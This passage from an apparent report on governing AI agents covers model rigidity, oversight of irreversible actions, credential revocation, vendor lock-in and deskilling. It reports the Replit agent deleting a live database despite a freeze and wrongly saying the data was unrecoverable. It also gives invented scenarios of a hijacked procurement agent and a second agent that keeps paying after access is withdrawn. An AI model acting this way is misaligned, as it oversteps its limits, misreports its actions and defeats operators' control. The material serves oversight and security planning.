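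This case doesn't contradict Aghion and Tirole, because an informed boss in their model knows the value of every project, including those her subordinate left out. But it means the clerk in the worked example may be less informed than 0.24 suggests. By checking that the invoice matches the order, the clerk learns whether the proposal is accurate, but not whether a better one exists.

Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers still give final approval. Park traces part of this influence to the vendor, which uses alignment training to make a model follow values such as safety and honesty. A company that buys access to the model cannot undo that training. The "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations the model can still produce after this training.

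To measure it, Park wrote 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and one that served profit or efficiency. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production or continue and monitor. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three added pressures: shareholders' interests, a financial crisis and competition. Park counted a reversal when a model favoured the cautious option under neutral wording but chose the other option in most of its answers under pressure.

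| Model | Dilemmas in which it first favoured the cautious option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

The two Llama rows are the most informative because they compare the same model before and after training. Park also calculates how far a model must move to reverse its choice. If it picks the cautious option with probability p, the distance to an even split is ½ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))), using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The distance is 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model that is nearly always cautious is much harder to shift than one that is usually cautious. The trained Llama reversed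 its choice in two of the four dilemmas with distances below 0.3 and in none of the nine with distances above 1. Nobody outside the vendor can observe how much movement the training allows, so outsiders can use the formula to rank decisions by how hard they are to reverse, but not to predict which ones a company could reverse.

Training also changed whose interests the model put first. In a second experiment, Park asked the untrained and trained versions of Llama to rank five groups in eight business decisions. With training, the share of answers that put shareholders first fell from 69% to 28%, while the share that put customers first rose from 8% to 42%. A company that adopts a model's rankings therefore takes on priorities it didn't set and may not have noticed.

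Some of this rigidity is welcome. A model that recommended contaminated food more readily whenever someone mentioned shareholders would be a poor adviser, and the added pressures gave the models no new facts to justify a change. The prompts were deliberately simple, so a company with detailed instructions might get more flexibility. Park tested only models, so the results don't show how often managers would have accepted the recommendations. They support asking models from several vendors, or having managers write down their own options before reading the model's.

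### Checking where actions become lasting

A person who cannot check everything can still choose what to check. Tomašev and colleagues recommend stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as executing a trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. The Singapore Consensus describes similar controls in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires a person to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations.

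The approach is most promising where few actions are irreversible. In Anthropic's sample of customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, 400 actions a day would include about three that needed careful review, and one person could spend two hours on each. A payments agent is harder to oversee this way because almost everything it does moves money. The manufacturer could still let it pay known suppliers their usual amounts and hold everything else for the clerk. If 20 requests a day involve a new bank account or an unusual sum, the clerk can check them all in 100 minutes and spend the rest of the shift checking a random sample of the routine payments.

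People also seem to judge better when the decisions are fewer and larger. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users, who approve 97% of individual prompts, reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting. Users are evidently reading the plans, though plans may also contain more to disagree with. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

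*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) followed one person who relied on this division almost completely. She had no formal training in software engineering, yet used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice uses for scheduling, payroll and notes. She could not have written the program herself, and she could not realistically supervise the work by reading every line. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

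She approved or revised each proposed approach before an agent wrote any code. The code then had to pass tests and a review by a separate agent, and she tried it in a private copy of the platform. The agents had no access to live data, and nothing reached the live version until she approved it. She decided which lessons the agents could carry into later sessions. For difficult decisions, she put the same question to models from several companies, none of which saw the others' answers. She delegated the coding and most of the technical review, but kept control over which of the agents' output became lasting.

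Her weakness was the evidence she used for those decisions. She could see for herself whether a scheduling page worked, but not whether a backup was usable. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so if ten out of a hundred checks had failed to run and the other ninety had passed, it would have shown 100%. In the most damaging incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations.

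This single case shows that a person who cannot check an agent's code can still decide what goes live, at least for six months and on a platform of this size. It can't show that the platform was secure or had fewer defects than another method would have produced, and Ferris and Bonilla make neither claim. They also warn that the operator may have described the system too favourably because she helped to create it. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have tended to miss the same errors. Their review therefore only partly satisfies DeBardeleben's principle that the process proposing an action should not also be its sole approver and auditor.

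The operator learned to distrust a test that had never failed, so she recreated known faults to see whether her tests caught them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing human reviewers the same way, by planting known errors in the agent's output. It adds that nobody should review work if they benefit from its approval. The manufacturer could add 20 false invoices a month to the clerk's queue and block the payments at a later step. If the clerk stops five of them, E for that kind of fraud is roughly 0.25, even if the log shows a human approval for every payment.

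## Credentials and permissions: what an agent can reach and how access is withdrawn

A clerk who reviews payments protects the manufacturer only if the agent cannot pay without the clerk's approval. The agent's credentials and permissions determine whether it can, whichever model it runs on.

### How an agent gets in

The simplest way to give an agent access is to let it log in as a person. If the manufacturer gives the agent a clerk's password for the invoice mailbox, the agent can read whatever the clerk can read, and the mail system can't distinguish between them. A service account belongs to a program instead of a person, so it can have its own name and permissions. Its weakness is that no particular event prompts anyone to close it, whereas a company usually closes a person's account when the person leaves.

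An API is an interface through which one program sends commands to another, and an API key is a secret string included with each command. Often, anyone who has the key can use it until somebody cancels it.

A delegated token gives more precise access. The finance manager signs in to the company's document store and agrees that the agent may read the contracts folder. The store then issues a token for that folder, usually for a limited time, and the agent presents the token without seeing the manager's password. OAuth is the usual standard for this. Booth and colleagues note that it is also the main way to authorise agents under the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. Industry groups want more access to work this way. *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, reports their request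 that agents be able to act for people without exposing those people's main credentials.

An agent can also pass on its access, for instance when it starts a second agent to handle part of a task. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper funded by Microsoft, Tang and Saadé (2026) recommend keeping records that let investigators reconstruct how authority moved from one agent to the next. Without such records, a bank may know which key was used to order a payment but not which agent used it or who gave that agent the key.

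| Form of access | What ends it | What else may happen |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed user account | A new password, and signing the account out everywhere | The clerk loses access until someone supplies the new password |
| Service account | Disabling the account | Other programs that use the account stop |
| API key | Cancelling the key | Every program with a copy of the key stops |
| Delegated token | Withdrawing the manager's consent | A token already in use may work until it expires |
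| Access passed to another agent | Ending the original grant and any separate credentials | Tasks that the first agent never performed may stop |

### How access outgrows the task

When an agent fails because it lacks a permission, the quickest fix is often to give it a broad one. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

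Copying an agent's configuration also copies its excess permissions. Suppose the manufacturer sets up an agent for expense claims by duplicating the payments agent's configuration. The new agent can now pay suppliers, which it never needs to do. A contractor then creates a bank key for a weekend test and sets no expiry date. A year later, the engineer who knew why the payments agent can open the payroll folder moves to another department. Her successor finds the permission and can't tell whether anything needs it. The successor leaves it in place because removing it might soon break something and keeping it causes no visible trouble.

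The agencies give an invented example of where this can lead. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into misusing them.

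Access doesn't always grow. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* audited 22 published systems that use language models to look after computer services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. The audit covers research up to August 2026, and companies may grant more access than researchers do. Still, it shows that people can build useful systems in this field without giving them permission to change anything.

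### Withdrawing one agent's access

At 2 p.m. an auditor discovers that the manufacturer's agent is paying a fraudulent supplier, and the finance director orders the IT department to revoke the agent's access. The company's register lists four credentials: the clerk's mailbox login, a service account in the accounting system, a bank key and a token for the contracts folder. It omits the contractor's test key for the bank, which a small second agent now uses to resend any payment the bank rejects.

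The administrators first have to find every account. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register with the agents that are running. The administrators could also ask the bank which keys have sent commands recently, although a month of records would miss a key a program uses only at the end of each quarter. They are in a hurry and rely on the register.

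Next the administrators identify what else relies on these credentials. The service account also exports the payroll file, which is due at 5 p.m., so disabling the account would delay everyone's wages. They can instead remove its permission to pay suppliers and leave its permission to export the file. They can give payroll its own account the following week.

At 2:20 they cancel the listed bank key, change the clerk's password and withdraw the finance manager's consent. Cancelling the key disables every copy of it. The contractor's key is a separate credential, so it still works.

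The administrators must then end the running sessions. Some systems check permissions only when a program starts, and the agencies warn that an attacker can later exploit that stale "allow" decision. Tokens can also delay the withdrawal of access. If the document store checks only a token's signature and expiry time, a one-hour token issued at 2:10 works until 3:10 even if it is cancelled sooner. The administrators therefore stop the agent's program as well as cancelling its credentials.

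The agent was partway through a batch of 40 payments. Its log marks 28 as sent, but the bank has completed only 25. If a clerk trusts the log and sends only the other 12, three suppliers will go unpaid, but resending the whole batch would pay 25 suppliers twice. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026), a proposed method for planning deployments, recommends recording what an agent attempted separately from what took effect, and designing retries so that they can't duplicate an action. For example, if each payment has a unique reference, the bank can refuse the second copy.

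Finally, the administrators check that nothing else is acting for the agent. They try each old credential to make sure it fails, then watch the company's bank account. At 2:45 another payment goes to the fraudulent supplier. After the administrators cancelled the first key, the bank began rejecting the agent's payments, and the second agent resent them with the contractor's key.

The order failed at the first step because the administrators relied on an incomplete register, but they could not see this until the last step. They dealt correctly with all four listed credentials, and the payments agent's log stopped showing new entries, as it would have if the order had worked. Without the final check, they could have reported in good faith that the agent was off.

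The agencies recommend that systems refuse any agent or key that is not in the register, which makes such gaps less dangerous. A program with a forgotten credential is then locked out rather than left to run unsupervised. The manufacturer can enforce this rule on its own systems but needs the bank's help to enforce it on the bank's.

The company could also ask the bank to block all electronic payments from its account. This would stop the fraud without any inventory, but it would also stop wages and payments to honest suppliers. With an incomplete inventory, the company can therefore still stop the agent, but only by stopping much else as well.

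### What is known about current practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used, general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. It records 45 kinds of information about each, drawn from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. Twenty of the agents had documented ways to pause or stop them. Four could carry out tasks autonomously but had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, a customer's only options were to stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

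Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so a missing description doesn't prove that a stop function is missing. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 developers made substantive comments. For access, it matters more that a documented stop button may pause an agent but leave all its credentials valid, so anyone who has copied the agent's bank key can still use it.

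The Index also suggests it may be hard to tell what needs stopping. Twelve of the 30 agents offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. Nine had documented isolation, which confines an agent to a separate environment where its mistakes can do less damage.

The evidence is weaker on how many machine accounts companies have lost track of. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey of unapproved agents from a vendor with an interest in making the problem look large. The survey also counts organisations, so a company with one unapproved agent counts the same as a company with a thousand.

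Official standards for agents are still incomplete. In a February 2026 paper on agent identity, Booth and colleagues asked how companies should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still lists it as soliciting comments on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the term that US agencies must now use for AI.) In its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project, NIST plans separate sets of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. So far, it has released only an annotated outline, which covers predictive AI.

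Companies can keep a register and cancel unused keys without waiting for these standards. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to a US government inquiry that established security practices still apply to agents but need adapting.

### An accident with legitimate access

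Revoking an agent's access is of little use when the agent can do the damage in seconds. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin described in public posts how a coding agent from the company Replit had deleted the live database of an application he was building with it. Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him the data could not be recovered, but he restored it. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company was introducing automatic separation of test and live databases.

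Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, so it restricted the agent only as far as the model followed it. The agent still had permission to delete the live data. If it had been able to reach only a test copy, the same mistake would have done almost no damage, which is why Replit's remedy addressed access. Cuneo and colleagues recommend more generally that, where feasible, companies enforce important prohibitions independently of how the agent interprets them.

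The six agencies give an invented example of the same weakness. An agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The agencies recommend that a person approve any deletion of critical records, and that agents have no permission to write to the logs that record their actions.

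The Replit accident is evidence of excess permission, but not of lock-in. Lemkin could have stopped using the agent at any time, and no established business process depended on it. The harm came from what the agent could reach during a few moments, so it would have happened even if withdrawing the agent had been effortless. A single famous case is also not enough to estimate how often such accidents happen.

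### Why access may be the easiest part to govern

Critics of the wider argument can reasonably say that people have the most power over an agent through its credentials. A credential is an entry in a system controlled by the company or by a supplier such as a bank. An administrator can cancel it in seconds, without the agent's cooperation or any understanding of the model. The same systems can log each use, cap transaction amounts and set an expiry date.

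Cancelling a credential is also easy to undo. If the administrators cut off the payments agent at 2:20 and find at 3:00 that the auditor was wrong, they can issue a new key and have the agent working again that afternoon. They can therefore act on a suspicion. Dismissing clerks is harder to reverse, because a company can't rehire and retrain them by the end of the day.

Much of the necessary technology predates AI agents. Booth and colleagues list SCIM, a standard that lets a company create, update and remove identities across many systems at once. They also list Next Generation Access Control, which can change a program's permissions when a specified event occurs. Tang and Saadé similarly recommend that companies adjust or withdraw an agent's authorisation as they observe its behaviour.

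On this view, the failure in the walkthrough was bad record-keeping, which is common and fixable. The manufacturer could have given each agent its own identity and each key an owner and an expiry date. The contractor's test key would then have expired before the fraud began.

This is a strong argument, and it refutes the idea that wide access by itself makes an agent ungovernable. Even with a very poor inventory, the manufacturer could block its bank account. The argument depends on agents being unable to create new access for themselves, so the agencies recommend that no agent be able to change its own privileges, and that any access it delegates without approval have an expiry timer and a record of who granted what. Whether models stay within these limits depends on their behaviour as well as their permissions.

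The case also does not address the disruption that stopping the agent can cause. An administrator can cancel the agent's key to the bank account in seconds, but suppliers will still expect payment the next morning.

### What tight access costs

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. The payments agent might be allowed to pay approved suppliers up to $10,000 each, but not to add a supplier or change a bank account. Short-lived access adds a time limit, so the agent must keep obtaining new credentials. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends and, for the most powerful actions, credentials issued only at the moment of use.

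Suppose the agent makes 40 payments an hour with tokens that the bank can't cancel before they expire. After the company withdraws its access, the agent could make up to 320 more payments if each token lasts eight hours, but at most 10 if each lasts 15 minutes. With the shorter tokens, however, the agent needs 32 tokens in an eight-hour day instead of one, and payments stop if the service that issues the tokens fails for half an hour.

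A forgotten agent can run for years on tokens that last 15 minutes if it renews them automatically. Short lifetimes ensure that access ends quickly once somebody decides to withdraw it. To make somebody decide, the company also needs a longer deadline, such as the expiry date that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for every agent.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program because nobody can list all the agent's actions in advance. Booth and colleagues pose this as an open question, and also ask what should happen when an agent combines data from several sources, since a user allowed to see each source might not be allowed to see the combined answer. A company can start with narrow access and let the agent request more, but each request takes a person's time, and reviewers who face too many requests stop reading them. Automatic checks also have drawbacks.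 Cuneo and colleagues say teams must justify the delay, expense, complexity and new ways of failing that come with each added layer of control.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this advice would make agents much less useful and would rule out using one to pay suppliers.

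A company that rejects such a strict limit may still find that least privilege does little to hinder routine work. Without permission to handle the 20 unusual requests among the manufacturer's 400 a day, the payments agent could still process the other 95%. Least privilege is much more limiting for an agent that repairs unfamiliar faults across a company's servers, because the next repair may require a permission the agent lacks.

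## How organisations come to depend on a system

How well the manufacturer copes without its payments agent depends on whether it relies on that one deployment, on the supplier or on AI in general.

It is easy to mistake evidence of one kind of dependence for evidence of another. Users who protest at the loss of a favourite model show that they are attached to it, but they might manage well with a different one. If doctors become worse at a task after using AI, their hospital may need some AI product, but it can still change brands. If three companies supply most models, a customer may still move freely among them.

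### How the ties form

Suppose the agent pays invoices within a day, where the clerks used to take three weeks. The purchasing department then negotiates discounts with 150 suppliers in return for next-day payment. If the agent fails, the manufacturer can't meet these contracts by going back to its old procedure, even if every clerk returns, because that procedure is too slow. The manufacturer now depends on AI in general rather than on this particular agent, since a rival agent could meet the same deadlines.

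Organisations give up their fallbacks for equally sensible reasons. The older invoice software costs $60,000 a year and nobody has opened it for months, so the finance director lets the licence lapse.

The agent's instructions tie the company more narrowly, to a single model. Over two years, staff add hundreds of lines to them, many of which correct that model's particular errors. If the model tends to read 3/4 as 4 March when a French supplier means 3 April, someone writes a rule to swap the day and month. Another model that reads the date correctly may apply the rule anyway and get it wrong. The company must therefore retest its instructions whenever it changes models, even if it stays with the same AI supplier. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* lets organisations whose workflows rely on an older model keep using it for a limited period while they adapt.

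Users also become attached to a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, after paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had said they needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Others had grown fond of GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as having a people-pleasing style.

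OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates users' attachment, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers but calculated the share across all users. The protest delayed the withdrawal by about six months. The resistance came from people and concerned a single model, whose users could switch to others from the same company.

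Businesses that had built GPT-4o into their own programs through the API kept it for longer than ChatGPT users did. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the retired models remained available through the API, and lists three GPT-5.1 models that left ChatGPT in March 2026. A customer that fits its work closely to one model therefore risks losing it on a date the supplier chooses.

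### Increasing returns and path dependence

Economists have a general account of how a product can keep its position after better ones appear. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, a property called increasing returns. This property can produce path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the technologies' merits.

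*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the article, illustrates this with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. Once one side is far enough ahead by chance, everybody joins it, and a small reward for changing sides would then achieve nothing. The winning side need not be the better one, and nobody could have predicted it from the drivers' preferences.

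In the model, customers arrive in random order and choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose a customer who prefers A gets a benefit of 10 + 0.1*a* from A and 8 + 0.1*b* from B, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier customers who chose each. For customers who prefer B, the 10 and 8 are swapped. At first, everyone chooses the technology they prefer. But once B is more than 20 customers ahead, the benefit of its larger following outweighs the two-point preference for A, so every new customer chooses B and its lead keeps growing.

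If equal numbers of customers prefer A and B, chance eventually gives one technology a lead large enough that even customers who prefer the other choose it. This takes 441 customers on average. The lead also makes later intervention expensive. When B is 50 ahead, the next customer who prefers A would need a subsidy worth more than three points to choose A, and each further sale of B increases the subsidy needed.

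Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* says that four leading journals rejected Arthur's 1983 paper over six years, and that the theory became prominent when people recognised increasing returns in technology markets, where a product with many users attracts more of them. This effect describes a messaging service better than a payments agent. The manufacturer gains little directly when another company adopts the same agent, although it may benefit from a larger pool of consultants and compatible tools.

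The model also leaves out the manufacturer's main problem. Arthur assumes that each customer chooses once and keeps the choice, so the model explains why newcomers all pick the same product, but not what prevents an existing customer from leaving. The economic historian Paul David's account is more useful here. According to the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, David listed three conditions: parts that must work together, increasing returns from using a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. Railway gauges meet all three, since a line that changes its gauge must relay its track and loses its connection to neighbouring lines. An agent connected to a bank, an accounting system and a hundred internal procedures easily meets the first condition but only partly meets the third, because rewriting instructions costs much less than relaying track.

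### When it pays to switch

Suppose the manufacturer now uses its supplier's agents in many workflows, or routine sequences of tasks, such as paying invoices or answering customers' complaints. A rival offers equally good agents for a flat fee that is $2 million a year lower. The company expects this difference to last three years, so switching would save it $6 million in fees. Moving each workflow would cost $200,000, mostly for rewriting instructions, reconnecting software and testing.

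Moving 20 workflows to the rival costs $4 million and leaves the company $2 million better off, while moving 40 costs $8 million and leaves it $2 million worse off. The company breaks even at 30. The rival's offer is the same in both cases, so the company has become harder to win over only because it uses its current supplier more widely. With 40 workflows, it would also tolerate up to $2 million in expected damage from its present agents before leaving.

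| Workflows | Cost of moving each | Total cost | Gain or loss over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200,000 | $4 million | $2 million gain |
| 40 | $200,000 | $8 million | $2 million loss |
| 40 | $100,000 | $4 million | $2 million gain |

If coding agents can rewrite the connections and run the tests, cutting the cost of moving each workflow to $100,000, the break-even point rises to 60 workflows and it becomes worthwhile for the larger company to move its 40. AI may therefore weaken the lock-in that AI deployments create. But migration may still be slow. A team that can safely move two workflows a month would need 20 months to move all 40, which is too long if an auditor wants the present agents stopped this week.

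In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis question whether such cases show that anything has gone wrong. They distinguish three forms of path dependence. In the first, history decides the outcome but nobody is worse off. In the second, people regret a choice but could not have known it was inferior when they made it. In the third, they could have known of a better, attainable alternative but still ended up with the worse one. Only the third implies a market error.

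The manufacturer with 40 workflows is probably an example of the second form, since it could not have foreseen the rival's offer. Given the cost of moving, it is right to stay, so keeping an old system is not always a mistake. The company's calculation includes only its own money, however, which is a concern for governance. If the agent's faults mainly hurt suppliers who go unpaid, staying can be profitable for the manufacturer and still be the wrong outcome.

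### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced software for spotting growths. The software was on for some days and off for others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

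The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower.

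Nobody assigned the doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests this extra workload may explain the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find.

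The result is harder to interpret because the doctors also found adenomas less often with AI switched on (in 25.3% of 734 examinations) than before the software arrived. They may have lost skill that the software only partly replaced, but haste or a different mix of patients could equally have lowered both rates, and the study's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Budzyń and colleagues favour the loss of skill, and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made less attentive.

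Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. Neither group was significantly worse at the end than at the beginning.

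Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors work without help again. The Norwegian trial is not conclusive either. The less experienced doctors had been learning for about 17 months between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss, and three of them performed no more than 25 examinations each in the last phase. Still, a hospital that withdrew its software should probably plan for a temporary dip in performance rather than assume the skill is permanently lost. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinicians losing skills to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

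### Whether people learn it at all

Beginners may never acquire the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

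The AI group scored 17% lower on the quiz and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had more practice. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. The gap matters for oversight as well as for fallbacks, because a company that relies on AI to write code needs people who can tell when the code is wrong.

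How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four participants had it write everything, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, taking 22 minutes and scoring 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have scored well anyway. The experiment also covered about an hour's work with one library, while real skills, as Shen and Tamkin note, take months or years to form.

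Larger experiments on simpler tasks had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions with or without AI, then took the AI away without warning. In their better-controlled fractions experiment, which analysed 585 people, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the others solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants' pay didn't depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than a clerk with suppliers waiting.

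A manager may not notice the loss of skill while the AI is working. In a logic-puzzle experiment, Wu, Belem and Fu (*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 2026) found that people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Predictions based on their assisted work overestimated how well they would do alone. A company could make the same mistake if it uses its staff's everyday output with the AI to judge how well they would manage without it.

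It remains unclear how far these results apply outside the laboratory. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose records more strongly suggested that AI was replacing their practice generally improved more slowly. This was not true of users who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI, perhaps because qualifying selects people who use AI to practise more effectively. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) avoids claiming that AI is eroding learning at scale. The experiments that can measure learning are small, and the data from AI products, which cover millions of people, don't show what those people can do unaided.

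### Companies that back out

Many organisations have given up AI without much difficulty. Zhou's hospital unit tried colonoscopy software for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with it and 41.8% without, and the unit did not continue using it. In a 2025 survey by the research firm S&P Global Market Intelligence, 42% of companies reported abandoning most of their AI projects before production, up from 17% a year earlier.

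These cases suggest that a company can still stop using AI soon after adopting it. They provide little evidence about systems that have run for years, because an organisation that stops at the trial stage still has its staff and its old procedures.

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered, and the company began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. Klarna could do this partly because other companies still employed and trained such workers. If most of them had made the same cuts, it would have found fewer people to hire. Klarna's successful return to hiring is therefore weak evidence that a whole industry could do the same.

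The supply of models is concentrated. Most of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that these three suppliers received 88% of what businesses spent on language models through APIs. But their individual shares had changed quickly. By the same estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Spending grew so fast in those years that the shares could have shifted without any customer leaving, so the figures show that the leading supplier could lose its lead, but not that its existing customers could easily switch.

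A company can also use several models at once. If the manufacturer sends a tenth of its invoices to a second supplier's agent, it keeps a tested alternative and can quickly send more invoices to that agent. The drawback is that it has to maintain two sets of instructions.

Competition can protect a company from overcharging without making it more likely to switch suppliers. In the switching example, if the current supplier matches the rival's fee after one year, switching saves only $2 million, which no longer justifies moving even 20 workflows. The company stays and pays the lower price.

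Easy switching, several suppliers and low prices make an organisation less dependent on any one supplier, but they do not bring back the clerks who used to do the work. If anything, they increase dependence on AI in general, because each fall in price makes paying people to do the same work look more wasteful. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in 2026, it likewise changed suppliers rather than returning to working without AI.

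### What an exit plan can restore

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would stop using a system and what it would do instead. The plan needs to match the kind of dependence.

| Dependence on | What the plan needs | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment | A copy of the instructions, and past cases with known correct answers | Run another agent on last month's invoices and compare the results |
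| One supplier | Data in a format others can read, and a contract with a second supplier | Send the second supplier some live work |
| AI in general | Trained people, a written procedure, and a list of what must be done first | Do part of the work without AI on a fixed day each month |

The tests matter because a written plan can be wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose two clerks test the plan by paying 40 invoices by hand on the first Tuesday of each month. In the first month they discover that the discount terms exist only in the agent's instructions, so they can't calculate what the company owes. They copy the terms into the manual. If they had discovered this only when the agent was actually withdrawn, they would have lost a day's work.

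Practice can also maintain skills. The Norwegian results suggest that experienced people may need little of it, but new clerks have to learn the work first. Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some reason to have new clerks process invoices themselves and ask the agent for explanations. The company should test all its clerks with the agent switched off, because how well they work with it is a poor guide to how well they can work without it.

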